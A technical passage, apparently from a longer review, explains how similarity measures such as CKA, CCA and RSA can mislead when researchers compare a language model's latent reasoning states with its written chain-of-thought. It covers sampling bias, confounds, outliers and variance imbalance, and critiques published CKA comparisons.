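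Each $u_i$ describes how the explicit run's hidden states vary across the problems along one principal direction, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along that direction. The $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the same quantities for the latent run. A pattern that both runs share counts in proportion to the product of its variances in the two runs, so a shared pattern with nine times the variance of another in both runs counts 81 times as much.

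### Whether stretching should count

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), by contrast, ignores stretching. It finds the weighted sum of $X$'s coordinates and the weighted sum of $Y$'s coordinates that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the squared correlations. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either system doesn't change the result. This is useful because the next layer of a network can undo such a transformation, as $U^{-1}$ did for the rotation above. For example, if a latent reasoner stores an intermediate result at a third of its usual size and the next layer multiplies it by three, the computation has hardly changed.

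Kornblith and colleagues argue against using a measure that is invariant to all invertible linear transformations. They proved that such a measure gives every pair of representations the same score when the hidden states have at least as many coordinates as there are problems, provided the states are linearly independent. For hidden states of 2,560 numbers, an investigator would need well over 2,560 problems. They also argue that scale carries information, because it affects training and because networks trained from different random seeds develop similar high-variance directions.

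"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from a different seed. For every layer of one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the CCA variants did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. On transformers, every measure did reasonably well, and one form of CCA slightly outperformed most of the others. The case for CKA over CCA is therefore weaker for language models than the image classifier results suggest.

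Procrustes distance is a further alternative. It rotates one set of hidden states to lie as close as possible to the other and reports the distance that remains:

$$\min_{Q} \| XQ - Y \|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2 \| X^\top Y \|_*}$$

Here $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\| \cdot \|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A distance of zero means a perfect match. Unlike CKA, this distance changes if one run's activations are uniformly larger or shifted, so researchers often center and rescale both sets first.

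### How CKA relates to RSA

For squared Euclidean distances, the two methods start from the same information, because a distance table follows directly from a similarity table:

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

The first term is constant along each row and the second is constant along each column, so subtracting row and column means removes both and leaves $-2$ times the centered similarities. Both systems have the factor of $-2$, so it cancels in the cosine. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, concludes that linear CKA is RSA on squared distances with this centering step added and a cosine in place of the correlation.

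Unlike CKA, ordinary RSA leaves out the diagonal and either subtracts only the overall mean or uses ranks, so the two usually give different numbers. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) found 12 versions of CKA in five code packages. The versions' scores for a single pair of data sets varied widely, so a CKA score is hard to interpret unless its source specifies the version.

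### Applying the measures to hidden and written reasoning

Row $i$ of both matrices has to come from the same problem. In the explicit run, the model can write its own solution, or the investigator can feed it a fixed one, which is called teacher forcing. Chang and colleagues used teacher forcing, which fixes where each step ends and which intermediate results appear, but the model may then be reading a solution it would not have written.

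The investigator also has to choose a layer. Chang and colleagues used the last layer for both runs, a natural choice because Coconut-style latent thoughts are last-layer hidden states. But the last layer is also used to predict the next token, and an intermediate result may be clearer in an earlier layer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* takes its hidden states from halfway up the network. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other avoids the choice, but two 12-layer networks give 144 scores, and the highest of them will look better than a score at a layer picked in advance.

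Positions are harder to match than layers. Comparing the two runs at the last token of the prompt would avoid pairing steps, but the runs may be at different stages there. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) trained models to answer without writing by gradually removing the written steps from the training text. Such a model must have done most of its reasoning by the last token of the prompt, while a model that writes its steps has yet to begin. If models work out their answers only as they write, as Kudo and colleagues found for multi-step arithmetic, a match at this position provides little evidence about the steps themselves.

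Comparing individual steps requires deciding which latent thoughts correspond to which written step, and there are rarely equal numbers of each. CODI always produces six latent thoughts, whether the solution has two steps or five. Some training methods supply a pairing. SIM-CoT adds a decoder to CODI's training that must rebuild each written step from the latent thought in the same position. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) contrasts this with CODI, which has no such target for each latent thought. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the model a fixed number of blocks of latent positions, one block per written step, with enough blocks for almost every solution in the data. These pairings make the comparison easier, but some of the agreement it finds will be a direct result of training for it.

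Without a trained pairing, researchers have to assume one. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) assigns a fixed number of written tokens to each latent step. At four tokens per latent step, a solution of 18 tokens fills five latent steps, with the last covering only two tokens. This rule assumes that every latent step covers the same amount of text, and it can split a single calculation between two steps. Chang and colleagues instead averaged a short run of neighboring latent thoughts for each written step. Averaging tolerates some imprecision in timing, but it blends intermediate results when neighboring thoughts hold different ones.

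A more cautious approach is to score every latent thought against every written step. If the latent reasoner follows the written order, the high scores should run roughly along the diagonal of the resulting matrix. A model that merged updates in parallel, as in Xu and Sato's analysis, would not show this diagonal. Scoring only one assumed pairing would give such a model a low score, and the reader could not tell why from that score alone.

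Each score should also use hidden states from only one written step, and only from problems that have that step. If all the steps are pooled, the score can be high just because both runs separate early steps from late ones, even if they disagree about every value. The standard form of CKA also drifts toward 1 when there are few problems and many coordinates, as Murphy and colleagues show.

### Four problems and two latent runs

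A small example shows what the scores can miss. Suppose each problem has an intermediate result $s$ and a last input $t$, like $s_2$ and $x_3$ in the modulo-50 task, but with each equal to either +1 or −1. Four problems cover all the combinations of $(s, t)$: (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1).

The explicit run stores $(s, 3t)$, which gives $s$ a variance of 1 and $t$ a variance of 9. Its hidden states for the four problems are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). A "$t$-only" latent run stores just $3t$. A "swapped" latent run stores $(3s, t)$, which keeps both values but exchanges their variances.

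Every column already averages zero. Since $s$ and $t$ are uncorrelated across the four problems, $X^\top X$ has 4 and 36 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{16 + 1296} = \sqrt{1312} \approx 36.22$. For the $t$-only run, $Y^\top Y$ is 36 and $Y^\top X$ is (0, 36). For the swapped run, $Y^\top Y$ has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, and $Y^\top X$ has 12 and 12. The scores are

$$\text{CKA}_{t\text{-only}} = \frac{36^2}{36 \times \sqrt{1312}} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{82}} \approx 0.99, \qquad \text{CKA}_{\text{swapped}} = \frac{12^2 + 12^2}{1312} = \frac{288}{1312} \approx 0.22$$

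For RSA, the six pairs of problems fall into three types with two pairs each. Their squared distances are:

| The two problems differ in | Explicit run | $t$-only run | Swapped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| $t$ | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| Both | 40 | 36 | 40 |

Subtracting each column's mean leaves (−22.67, 9.33, 13.33) for the explicit run, (−24, 12, 12) for the $t$-only run and (9.33, −22.67, 13.33) for the swapped run. The Pearson correlation of the explicit run with the $t$-only run is $816 / \sqrt{778.67 \times 864} \approx 0.99$. Its correlation with the swapped run is $-245.33 / 778.67 \approx -0.32$.

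CKA and RSA give different scores for the swapped run because RSA leaves out the diagonal. With the zeros restored, each row of the explicit run's table contains 0, 4, 36 and 40, and the matching entries for the swapped run are 0, 36, 4 and 40. Both rows average 20, and subtracting 20 gives (−20, −16, 16, 20) and (−20, 16, −16, 20). The products of matching entries add up to 288, and the squares of either row add up to 1,312. The correlation is therefore 288/1,312 ≈ 0.22, which equals the CKA score, as Williams's result requires. RSA scores also depend on the type of correlation used. Without the diagonal, Spearman correlation gives 0.87 for the $t$-only run and 0.50 for the swapped run.

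| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | $t$-only run | Swapped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, constant shift | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| RSA (squared distances, Pearson) | Rotation, uniform scaling, constant shift | 0.99 | −0.32 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, constant shift | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (lower is closer) | Rotation | 2 | 5.66 |

CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance all place the $t$-only run closer to the explicit run than the swapped run, even though the $t$-only run has completely lost the intermediate result $s$. Its hidden state is 3 for both (+1, +1) and (−1, +1), so no function of that state can recover $s$. In the swapped run, dividing the first coordinate by 3 gives exactly $s$, and the second coordinate is $t$. The next layer's weights could rescale these two coordinates to match the explicit run's hidden states. CCA correctly gives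 the swapped run a perfect score, but it also gives the $t$-only run a perfect score, because it averages over the number of dimensions in the smaller of the two spaces being compared, and the $t$-only run has just one dimension.

This limitation also arises with more than four problems. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that exact maps between two representations do not guarantee a high linear CKA score, because the representations may weight their shared directions differently. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that CKA and CCA can both be interpreted as measuring how well the best linear readouts from two systems agree, averaged over many possible targets. This average can be high even when the systems disagree about the one target that matters here, $s$.

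The 0.22 reflects a real difference in geometry, since the explicit run separates problems mainly by $t$ and the swapped run mainly by $s$. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a distance table as a record of which distinctions a system emphasizes. But we can't infer from the geometry that the swapped run lacks an intermediate result, or that the $t$-only run has one. Trained networks often have similar imbalances in variance, for reasons that may be unrelated to how much a value matters to the answer.

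Rescaling every direction to equal variance before computing CKA would rank the two runs correctly, with 0.71 for the $t$-only run and 1 for the swapped run. In a real network, though, it would also magnify directions that contain only noise and, like CCA, would require more problems than coordinates.

Choosing problems in which $t$ is always +1 works better, because centering then removes $t$ and leaves only variation in $s$. The swapped run then scores 1, while the $t$-only run has no variation to compare. On the modulo-50 task, an investigator could similarly fix $x_3$ at 6 and vary $x_1$ and $x_2$. But the hidden states would still differ in $x_1$ and $x_2$ as well as in $s_2$, so two runs that both store the inputs and never multiply them could score high.

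## Why RSA and CKA scores can mislead

In the four-problem example, a run that had completely lost an intermediate result scored 0.99 because of unequal variance. RSA and CKA can also go wrong in several other ways. Two unrelated runs can score close to 1, and two runs that compute the same function can score close to 0. Statistical corrections deal with some of these faults, but others require different problems or a different kind of test.

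### Few problems and many coordinates

Suppose two runs have nothing in common. Their matrices $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows (problems) and $p$ columns (coordinates), and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of the similarity table $K = XX^\top$ is a sum of $p$ squares, so it is close to $p$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $p$ independent products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so it has mean 0 and variance $p$.

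When CKA multiplies the matching entries of $K$ and $L$, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel. The $n$ diagonal products do not cancel, because each is about $p^2$. Ignoring the small effect of centering,

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij} \approx np^2, \qquad \|K\|_F^2 \approx n(p^2 + 2p) + n(n-1)p = np(p + n + 1)$$

The second expression also holds for $L$, so

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np(p+n+1)} = \frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

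With 200 problems and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, two unrelated runs get a CKA score of about 0.95. With 1,000 problems they still score 0.80, and getting below 0.05 would take about 78,000 problems. These high scores come entirely from the diagonals of the similarity matrices, which record only how similar each problem is to itself.

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the bias. For normally distributed states, the number that matters is the participation ratio

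$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. It equals $p$ if all the variances are equal and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, note that this effective dimension is usually far smaller than the number of coordinates. If $d$ is 50, two unrelated runs score about 0.20 on 200 problems.

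The bias can also create false trends within a study, because fewer problems have a sixth step than a second. If 1,000 problems have a second step and 100 have a sixth, the formula with $p = 4{,}096$ gives 0.80 for the second step and 0.98 for the sixth. Hidden and written reasoning would seem to converge at later steps, even if they were unrelated throughout.

Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by comparing image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity, then shuffling the recordings so that images no longer matched the responses to them. For one type of recording, magnetoencephalography, shuffling left the ordinary CKA score unchanged.

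Debiased CKA, which they recommend, leaves out the diagonal. It sets the diagonal of $K$ to zero and replaces every other entry with

$$\tilde{K}_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{r_i + r_j}{n-2} + \frac{T}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

where $r_i$ is the sum of row $i$ and $T$ is the sum of the whole table, both without the diagonal. After the same treatment of $L$, the score is the cosine between the two tables. It can be negative, and unrelated runs score about 0. In tests on random matrices with 1,024 rows, it stayed there as one matrix grew from 10 columns to 250,000. Ordinary RSA also leaves out the diagonal, so it avoids this bias.

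*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that the correction leaves a slight bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is still slightly biased. It also shows that CKA is biased when researchers record only some of a system's neurons, which is a serious problem for brain recordings but not for a language model whose hidden states are fully available.

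Debiasing also can't remove the random variation that comes from using few problems. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA scores between vision models were stable with 10,000 images. Scores from a nonlinear kernel that emphasizes close neighbors still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images.

A shuffled control works for any similarity measure, including those with no debiased version. The investigator repeatedly shuffles how the problems in one run are paired with those in the other, and compares the real score with the shuffled scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrated CKA this way and got results close to those from debiased CKA.

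### Similarity inherited from the question

Two runs that process the same questions can have similar geometry because both reflect which questions resemble each other. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this with ResNet-18, an image classifier. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, and compared their first layers on 20 images. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images. With so few images, the bias from the diagonal may have raised both scores, but it doesn't explain why the random pair scored higher.

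Their correction subtracts the part of each similarity table that the inputs predict. If $K^0$ is the table of similarities between the raw inputs, the adjusted table is

$$K' = K - \hat{\alpha} K^0, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}$$

The coefficient $\hat{\alpha}$ comes from an ordinary linear regression of $K$ on $K^0$. The method then removes any negative eigenvalues from $K'$, so that $K'$ is again a valid table of dot products, and computes CKA as usual. Deconfounded CKA was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

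In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on one set of images with a network trained on another. For each measure, they counted how many of these 50 pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. With ordinary CKA, none did in the third of eight blocks of layers when the random networks were produced using noise. With deconfounded CKA, all 50 did in each of the first four blocks, but at most 4% did in the fifth and almost none after that. The correction therefore helps most in early layers, where hidden states still resemble the input.

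For a language model, $K^0$ could be computed from the average embedding of each question's tokens. Subtracting $K^0$ may also remove some of the similarity an investigator is looking for, because larger inputs tend to give larger intermediate results in ordinary arithmetic. The geometry of the results therefore partly follows that of the inputs.

If a latent reasoner and its explicit counterpart started from the same pretrained weights, some of their similarity may predate any training on reasoning. Comparing each with the original pretrained model would help show how much.

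### Outliers and displaced groups

Davari and colleagues studied two copies of the same hidden states that differ only because one group of problems has moved together in one copy. They proved that as the group moves farther away, linear CKA between the two copies approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{d}$$

Here $\rho$ is the group's share of the problems, $\bar{x}_S$ is its average centered hidden state in the unmoved copy, and $d$ is the participation ratio. The group can be a single problem. If $d$ is 50 and the hidden state of one typical problem out of 1,000 moves far enough, CKA falls to about 0.007, even though the other 999 haven't moved.

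A single problem whose activations lie far from the others can distort RSA and CKA scores because it puts nearly all the variance into one direction. The similarity table then mostly shows that this problem differs from the rest. Yet the network's output can stay the same, because the next layer ignores that direction if its weights are perpendicular to it.

Davari and colleagues took an image classifier's hidden states for 10,000 images and moved the states of one class without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered states fell to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy.

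They also trained a network to change its CKA scores while preserving its outputs. In one case the training made all the layers score as similar, and in another it arranged the layer-by-layer scores into a picture of a Christmas tree. Accuracy was 85.9% before this training and about 85.5% afterwards in both cases. In the network whose layers scored as similar, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, as the theorem would suggest.

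Davari and colleagues note that such displacements may never arise in many applications of CKA. An investigator can look for them by plotting the hidden states along their main directions and recomputing the score without the most extreme problems. RSA with rank correlation resists a single outlier. With 1,000 problems, each appears in only 0.2% of the pairs, and its distances can't rise above the top rank however far its hidden state moves. Ranks offer less protection when a large group moves, because many pairs change rank. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance.

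### Why easy values get more variance

Ordinary training produces imbalances similar to the artificial one in the four-problem example. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Each network had two separate outputs. The easy output copied one of the inputs, and the hard output was 1 if the sum of four other inputs was odd and 0 if it was even. After training, the networks got both outputs right on new lists.

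The last hidden layer has to supply both the easy value and the hard value to the output layer, which reads each with a linear function, so the two values play equivalent roles there. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy value accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. If each value occupied a single direction, agreement about the easy value would count about 100 times as much in CKA as agreement about the hard one.

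Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn the easy output first, and training them on the hard one first narrowed it. The rest seems to arise because networks can compute a hard output in more than one way. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These two methods produce different intermediate values, so networks that compute the same hard output can have different geometry.

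Such imbalances distort RSA. Networks trained on both outputs looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard outputs resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier outputs from the same inputs. Anyone who inferred similar computation from similar geometry would have grouped these networks wrongly.

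In a reasoning problem, the numbers copied from the question are easy, while products and remainders are hard, so a score that covers all of them may mostly compare how two runs store the question. Output order could also skew the score, because Lampinen and colleagues found that transformers tend to give more variance to values that they output earlier in a sequence. A model that writes its steps outputs the intermediate results before the answer, while a latent reasoner never outputs them. The two models could therefore use the same intermediate result but give it very different amounts of variance.

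Researchers often treat the similarity between two systems of the same kind, such as two people's brains, as the highest score a model could reach. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this ceiling can be too low because the two systems may encode important values in incompatible ways. A latent reasoner could therefore match a text model as closely as two text models match each other and still lack some intermediate results that both text models use.

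### Problems that create or hide a match

Two systems can also get a high similarity score because they respond to different properties that happen to vary together across the chosen inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. They trained one image classifier normally and another on images in which a single added pixel indicated the category, such as dog or airplane. The second classifier relied entirely on the pixel. Its accuracy was perfect when the pixel was present and close to guessing when it was absent.

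Dujmović and colleagues chose the pixel's position for each category so that the distances between positions matched the distances between categories in the normal classifier. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two classifiers was about as high as between two normally trained ones. The score was much lower on images without the pixel, or when the positions weren't matched this way.

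That arrangement was deliberate, but similar ones can arise by accident. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to the natural hierarchy of the categories, putting those for animate things close together and those for faces closer still. The resulting network matched human brain recordings as well as a normally trained network did. Word problems have a similar structure. Problems about discounts tend to involve percentages, for example, so a run that encodes the topic could match a run that encodes the operation.

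Researchers can regress out a confound only if they know what it is, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that reliably removes unknown confounds from complex inputs. They recommend testing on several sets of inputs, including some designed so that competing explanations predict different results. They also favor comparing a system's distance table with one built from an explicit hypothesis.

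The modulo-50 task makes this fairly easy. With $x_3$ fixed at 6, the pairs (3, 4), (4, 3) and (2, 6) for $x_1$ and $x_2$ all give $s_2 = 13$ on the written route, but $x_2 x_3$ on the closed-form route is 24, 18 and 36. If $x_2$ stays at 4 while $x_1$ varies, $s_2$ changes but the closed-form values stay at 24 and 7. The predicted distance tables therefore differ between the two routes for a set that includes both kinds of problem.

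Symmetries in the inputs can lower the score between systems that work equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred direction. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, four test directions at those angles each activate a different neuron, so the dot products between the responses to them are all zero. If the preferred directions all turn by 45 degrees, each test direction activates two neurons and shares one with each of its neighbors, so the dot products between neighbors are no longer zero.

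A linear readout recovers the direction perfectly from either version, yet CKA between the two versions on these four test directions is only 0.82. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved that turning the code in this way does not affect performance on a task that treats all directions alike, provided the readout turns with it. The similarity table stays the same only if the turn rotates or reflects the hidden states, which it doesn't in this example.

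Addition modulo 50 has a comparable symmetry, since shifting one input by any amount shifts the sum by the same amount. So two networks could place the same 50 values around a circle and add them equally well, yet still get an imperfect RSA or CKA score when compared. Multiplication lacks this symmetry, so the argument doesn't directly apply to the full modulo-50 task.

### When geometry follows function

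*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how much the geometry of hidden states can vary between simple networks that compute the same function. The networks are linear with one hidden layer, so the hidden state is $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. Since $W_2$ can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden states, networks with the same output can stretch them in almost any way.

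The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that have nothing to do with the task, as long as $W_2$ cancels them. Braun and colleagues used this to build a network that solved its task perfectly while its hidden states formed the outline of an elephant. The network's function can also change while its hidden geometry stays the same, because altering $W_2$ alone changes the output but not the hidden states.

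Trained networks often do have geometry that reflects their task, so Braun and colleagues looked for practical requirements that would explain it. Accuracy on new data doesn't explain it, because that accuracy depends only on the product $W_2 W_1$. Robustness to input noise doesn't explain it either, because noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2 W_1\|_F^2$ to the expected error, which also depends only on the product.

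Noise in the weights is different. For a network that fits its training data as well as possible, and with suitably scaled noise, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|H\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + c\right)$$

where $H$ contains the hidden states for the $P$ training examples and $c$ doesn't depend on the choice of solution. The first term appears because the hidden state multiplies any error in $W_2$, and the second because $W_2$ multiplies any error in $W_1$. With a single hidden neuron, doubling its activity and halving its output weight leaves the output unchanged, but makes the first term four times as large and the second a quarter as large. Only one scale minimizes the total. With many neurons, the same trade-off fixes the hidden states completely except for rotations and reflections, which don't affect linear CKA or RSA on Euclidean distances. All the most robust networks for a task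 therefore have the same similarity table.

Braun and colleagues simulated networks that drifted among equally good solutions. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably when nothing else constrained the solutions, and stayed constant when both networks had to be robust to weight noise. Scores also stayed constant when both networks had the smallest possible weights, which common training methods encourage. But these two constraints usually produce different similarity tables, so a noise-robust network and a smallest-weight network get an imperfect score even when they compute the same function.

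Braun and colleagues found broadly similar results in a small nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They could reshape its hidden states without changing its output, and most of the reshaped versions lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

The scores are therefore most trustworthy when both networks learned the same task under the same pressure toward a particular geometry. Hidden and written reasoning probably don't meet that condition, even setting aside the differences between transformers and linear networks. When a model writes, the text passes each result on to the next step, so its last-layer hidden state only has to select the next token. A latent thought has to supply later steps with the information that the text would have contained. These different demands could push training toward a different well-defined geometry for each, even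 when both processes use the same intermediate results.

The training data also affects similarity. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks to learn the same function from separate noisy samples. For linear networks with more training examples than input dimensions, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn:

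$$\rho^* = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}}$$

SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training data, and $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. If signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.09 at $\alpha = 1.1$, 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.91 at $\alpha = 11$. Similarity was lowest near $\alpha = 1$, where a network has just enough parameters to fit its examples exactly.

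Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real data. Their similarity measure was based on nearest neighbors instead of CKA, so their numbers can't be compared directly with CKA scores. They also found that networks that performed better on new data were not always more similar to each other. A latent reasoner and a text model could therefore get a low score because their training data was noisy or scarce.

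### What high and low scores support

A high RSA or CKA score is informative only if it clearly exceeds the scores from shuffled problems and from similarity between the questions. It is then evidence that both runs separate those problems in similar ways, at the layers and steps compared, along the directions with the most variance. It doesn't show that both runs contain a particular intermediate result or use it. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, concludes that the standard measures can't distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks that only produce indistinguishable overall outputs.

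High scores are stronger evidence when competing explanations predict different results on the test problems. For example, modulo-50 problems can be chosen so that the written and closed-form routes predict different distances. If a latent thought and a written step still match closely on these problems, and the written run's own geometry follows $s_2$, the closed-form route becomes a less plausible account of the latent thought. A close match on ordinary word problems would not count against the closed-form route in the same way.

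A low score is evidence that the geometry of the representations differs on the problems tested. The steps may still be the same, because rescaling, a few outliers, a different output order or noisy training data can all lower the score. If two text models trained on comparable data from different random seeds score highly against each other on the same problems, ordinary variation between training runs probably didn't cause the low score. Even then, the latent reasoner might hold the same intermediate results in a different form.

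Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks can give the same outputs even when their hidden states differ. If their outputs differ, their hidden states must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. A low score between a latent reasoner and its explicit counterpart is therefore a reason to look for a different computation, but it is not evidence of what that computation would be.

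## What similarity scores have shown about reasoning in language models

Researchers have computed CKA for language models on reasoning problems several times. As of December 2026, only Chang and colleagues appear to have published a CKA comparison of latent thoughts with written steps, and no published study seems to have made that comparison with RSA. Related studies compare different models, or one model under different prompts. Their results are still useful because they show how high two systems can score before either has written a step, or even before training.

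### Latent thoughts and written steps

Chang and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI versions of models with three to eight billion parameters, each using six latent thoughts. They sampled 1,000 problems from GSM8K and computed linear CKA between the latent thoughts and the last-layer hidden states at the end of each written step. They report a high score and conclude that latent thoughts are compressed but faithful encodings of the written steps.

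The score comes from a batch of only 64 reasoning steps. The larger models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and by the formula for sampling bias, two unrelated runs with states that size would score about 0.98. With an effective dimension of 50, they would still score 0.43. Chang and colleagues report neither the effective dimension nor a score for shuffled problems, so readers can't tell how much of the similarity is real. The batch may also pool first steps with later ones, which can inflate the score.

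Their other evidence has similar gaps. They trained a linear map to predict the written-step states from the latent thoughts. The predictions' cosine similarity to the true states was 0.61 higher than that of the unmapped latent thoughts. But the two sets of states lie in different regions, so a map that returned the average written-step state for every problem could also achieve much of this gain. Moving latent thoughts toward the map's predictions raised accuracy on three math benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Edits guided by a function trained only on the latent runs raised it by 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on resemblance to written steps.

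Chang and colleagues also replaced the reasoning for one problem with the reasoning for another. Replacing the written chain changed 95% of answers, while replacing the latent thoughts changed 2.5%. Even if the two kinds of reasoning share some geometry, they differed greatly in how much they influenced the answer.

A better baseline than unrelated data would be a model that resembles a latent reasoner but lacks its feedback loop. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on Coconut's curriculum, with learned tokens in place of latent thoughts. It reproduced several patterns that earlier work had taken as signs of latent reasoning. The researchers did not compute CKA. If a CKA comparison showed that this control matched the written steps as closely as Coconut did, the feedback loop could not explain the match.

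Plots of hidden states are harder to interpret than CKA scores. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026) plots the hidden states of a nine-billion-parameter model on one competition problem, where the latent tokens form a compact cluster apart from most of the text tokens. A constant offset between the two could explain the separation, and with only one problem plotted, the pattern can't be compared across problems.

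### Similarity that training produced

A high similarity score between CODI's student and teacher at the colon before the answer is weak evidence that they reason the same way, because the distillation loss trains their hidden states to match there. If training removed every difference at that position, CKA and RSA would both be 1 regardless of what the six latent thoughts contained. On the modulo-50 task, a student that reached 29 through 24 and 7 could match a teacher that wrote 13 as an intermediate step.

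A high score on new problems would show that the student had learned a general way to reach the teacher's final state, but it would show little about the steps in between. Separate runs that are about to give the same answer tend to have similar hidden states at this point anyway. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compared last-layer hidden states across a model's correct written solutions to the same problem. Their cosine similarity was about 0.4 within the reasoning, higher just before the answer, and above 0.9 in the answer itself.

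An investigator could reduce the effect of shared answers by using only problems with the same answer. On the modulo-50 task, 13 × 6 + 1, 14 × 2 + 1 and 4 × 7 + 1 all give 29, so $s_2$ can vary while the answer stays fixed. If the student's hidden states at the colon still varied with $s_2$ as the teacher's did, the match would involve more than the answer. But the distillation loss also favors such a match, because it trains the student to copy everything in the teacher's state, including leftover traces of earlier steps.

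Training can also force a match at each latent thought. *OPLD* (2026), a method for answering questions about images, trains a student to align its eight latent states with those of a teacher that also reasons in vectors but sees extra information. According to the paper, a teacher and student at the same step may not be at the same stage of reasoning.

The training method can shape latent thoughts even without a separate loss term for each one. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that CODI's latent thoughts converge on two regions and move between them before the answer. Coconut's latent thoughts are more clearly separated, which the paper attributes to Coconut's staged curriculum. Both methods learn from written solutions, so a low similarity score between latent thoughts and written steps could reflect the training method as well as a difference in the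 steps themselves.

### Different models reading the same problem

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar hidden states also reason similarly. They used 800 problems and 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A quarter of the problems came from GSM8K, and the rest tested science, common sense and common misconceptions. Most of their scores are averages of linear CKA over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

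| Comparison | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that 0–4 models solved, then problems that 10–14 solved | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| The same comparison within GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Layers before the "decision", then layers after it | 0.875 | 0.274 |
| Pairs of untrained networks, then pairs of trained ones | 0.864 | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang recorded every hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any text. The scores therefore compare how different models process a question. They use no hidden states from written reasoning, and none of the models is a latent reasoner.

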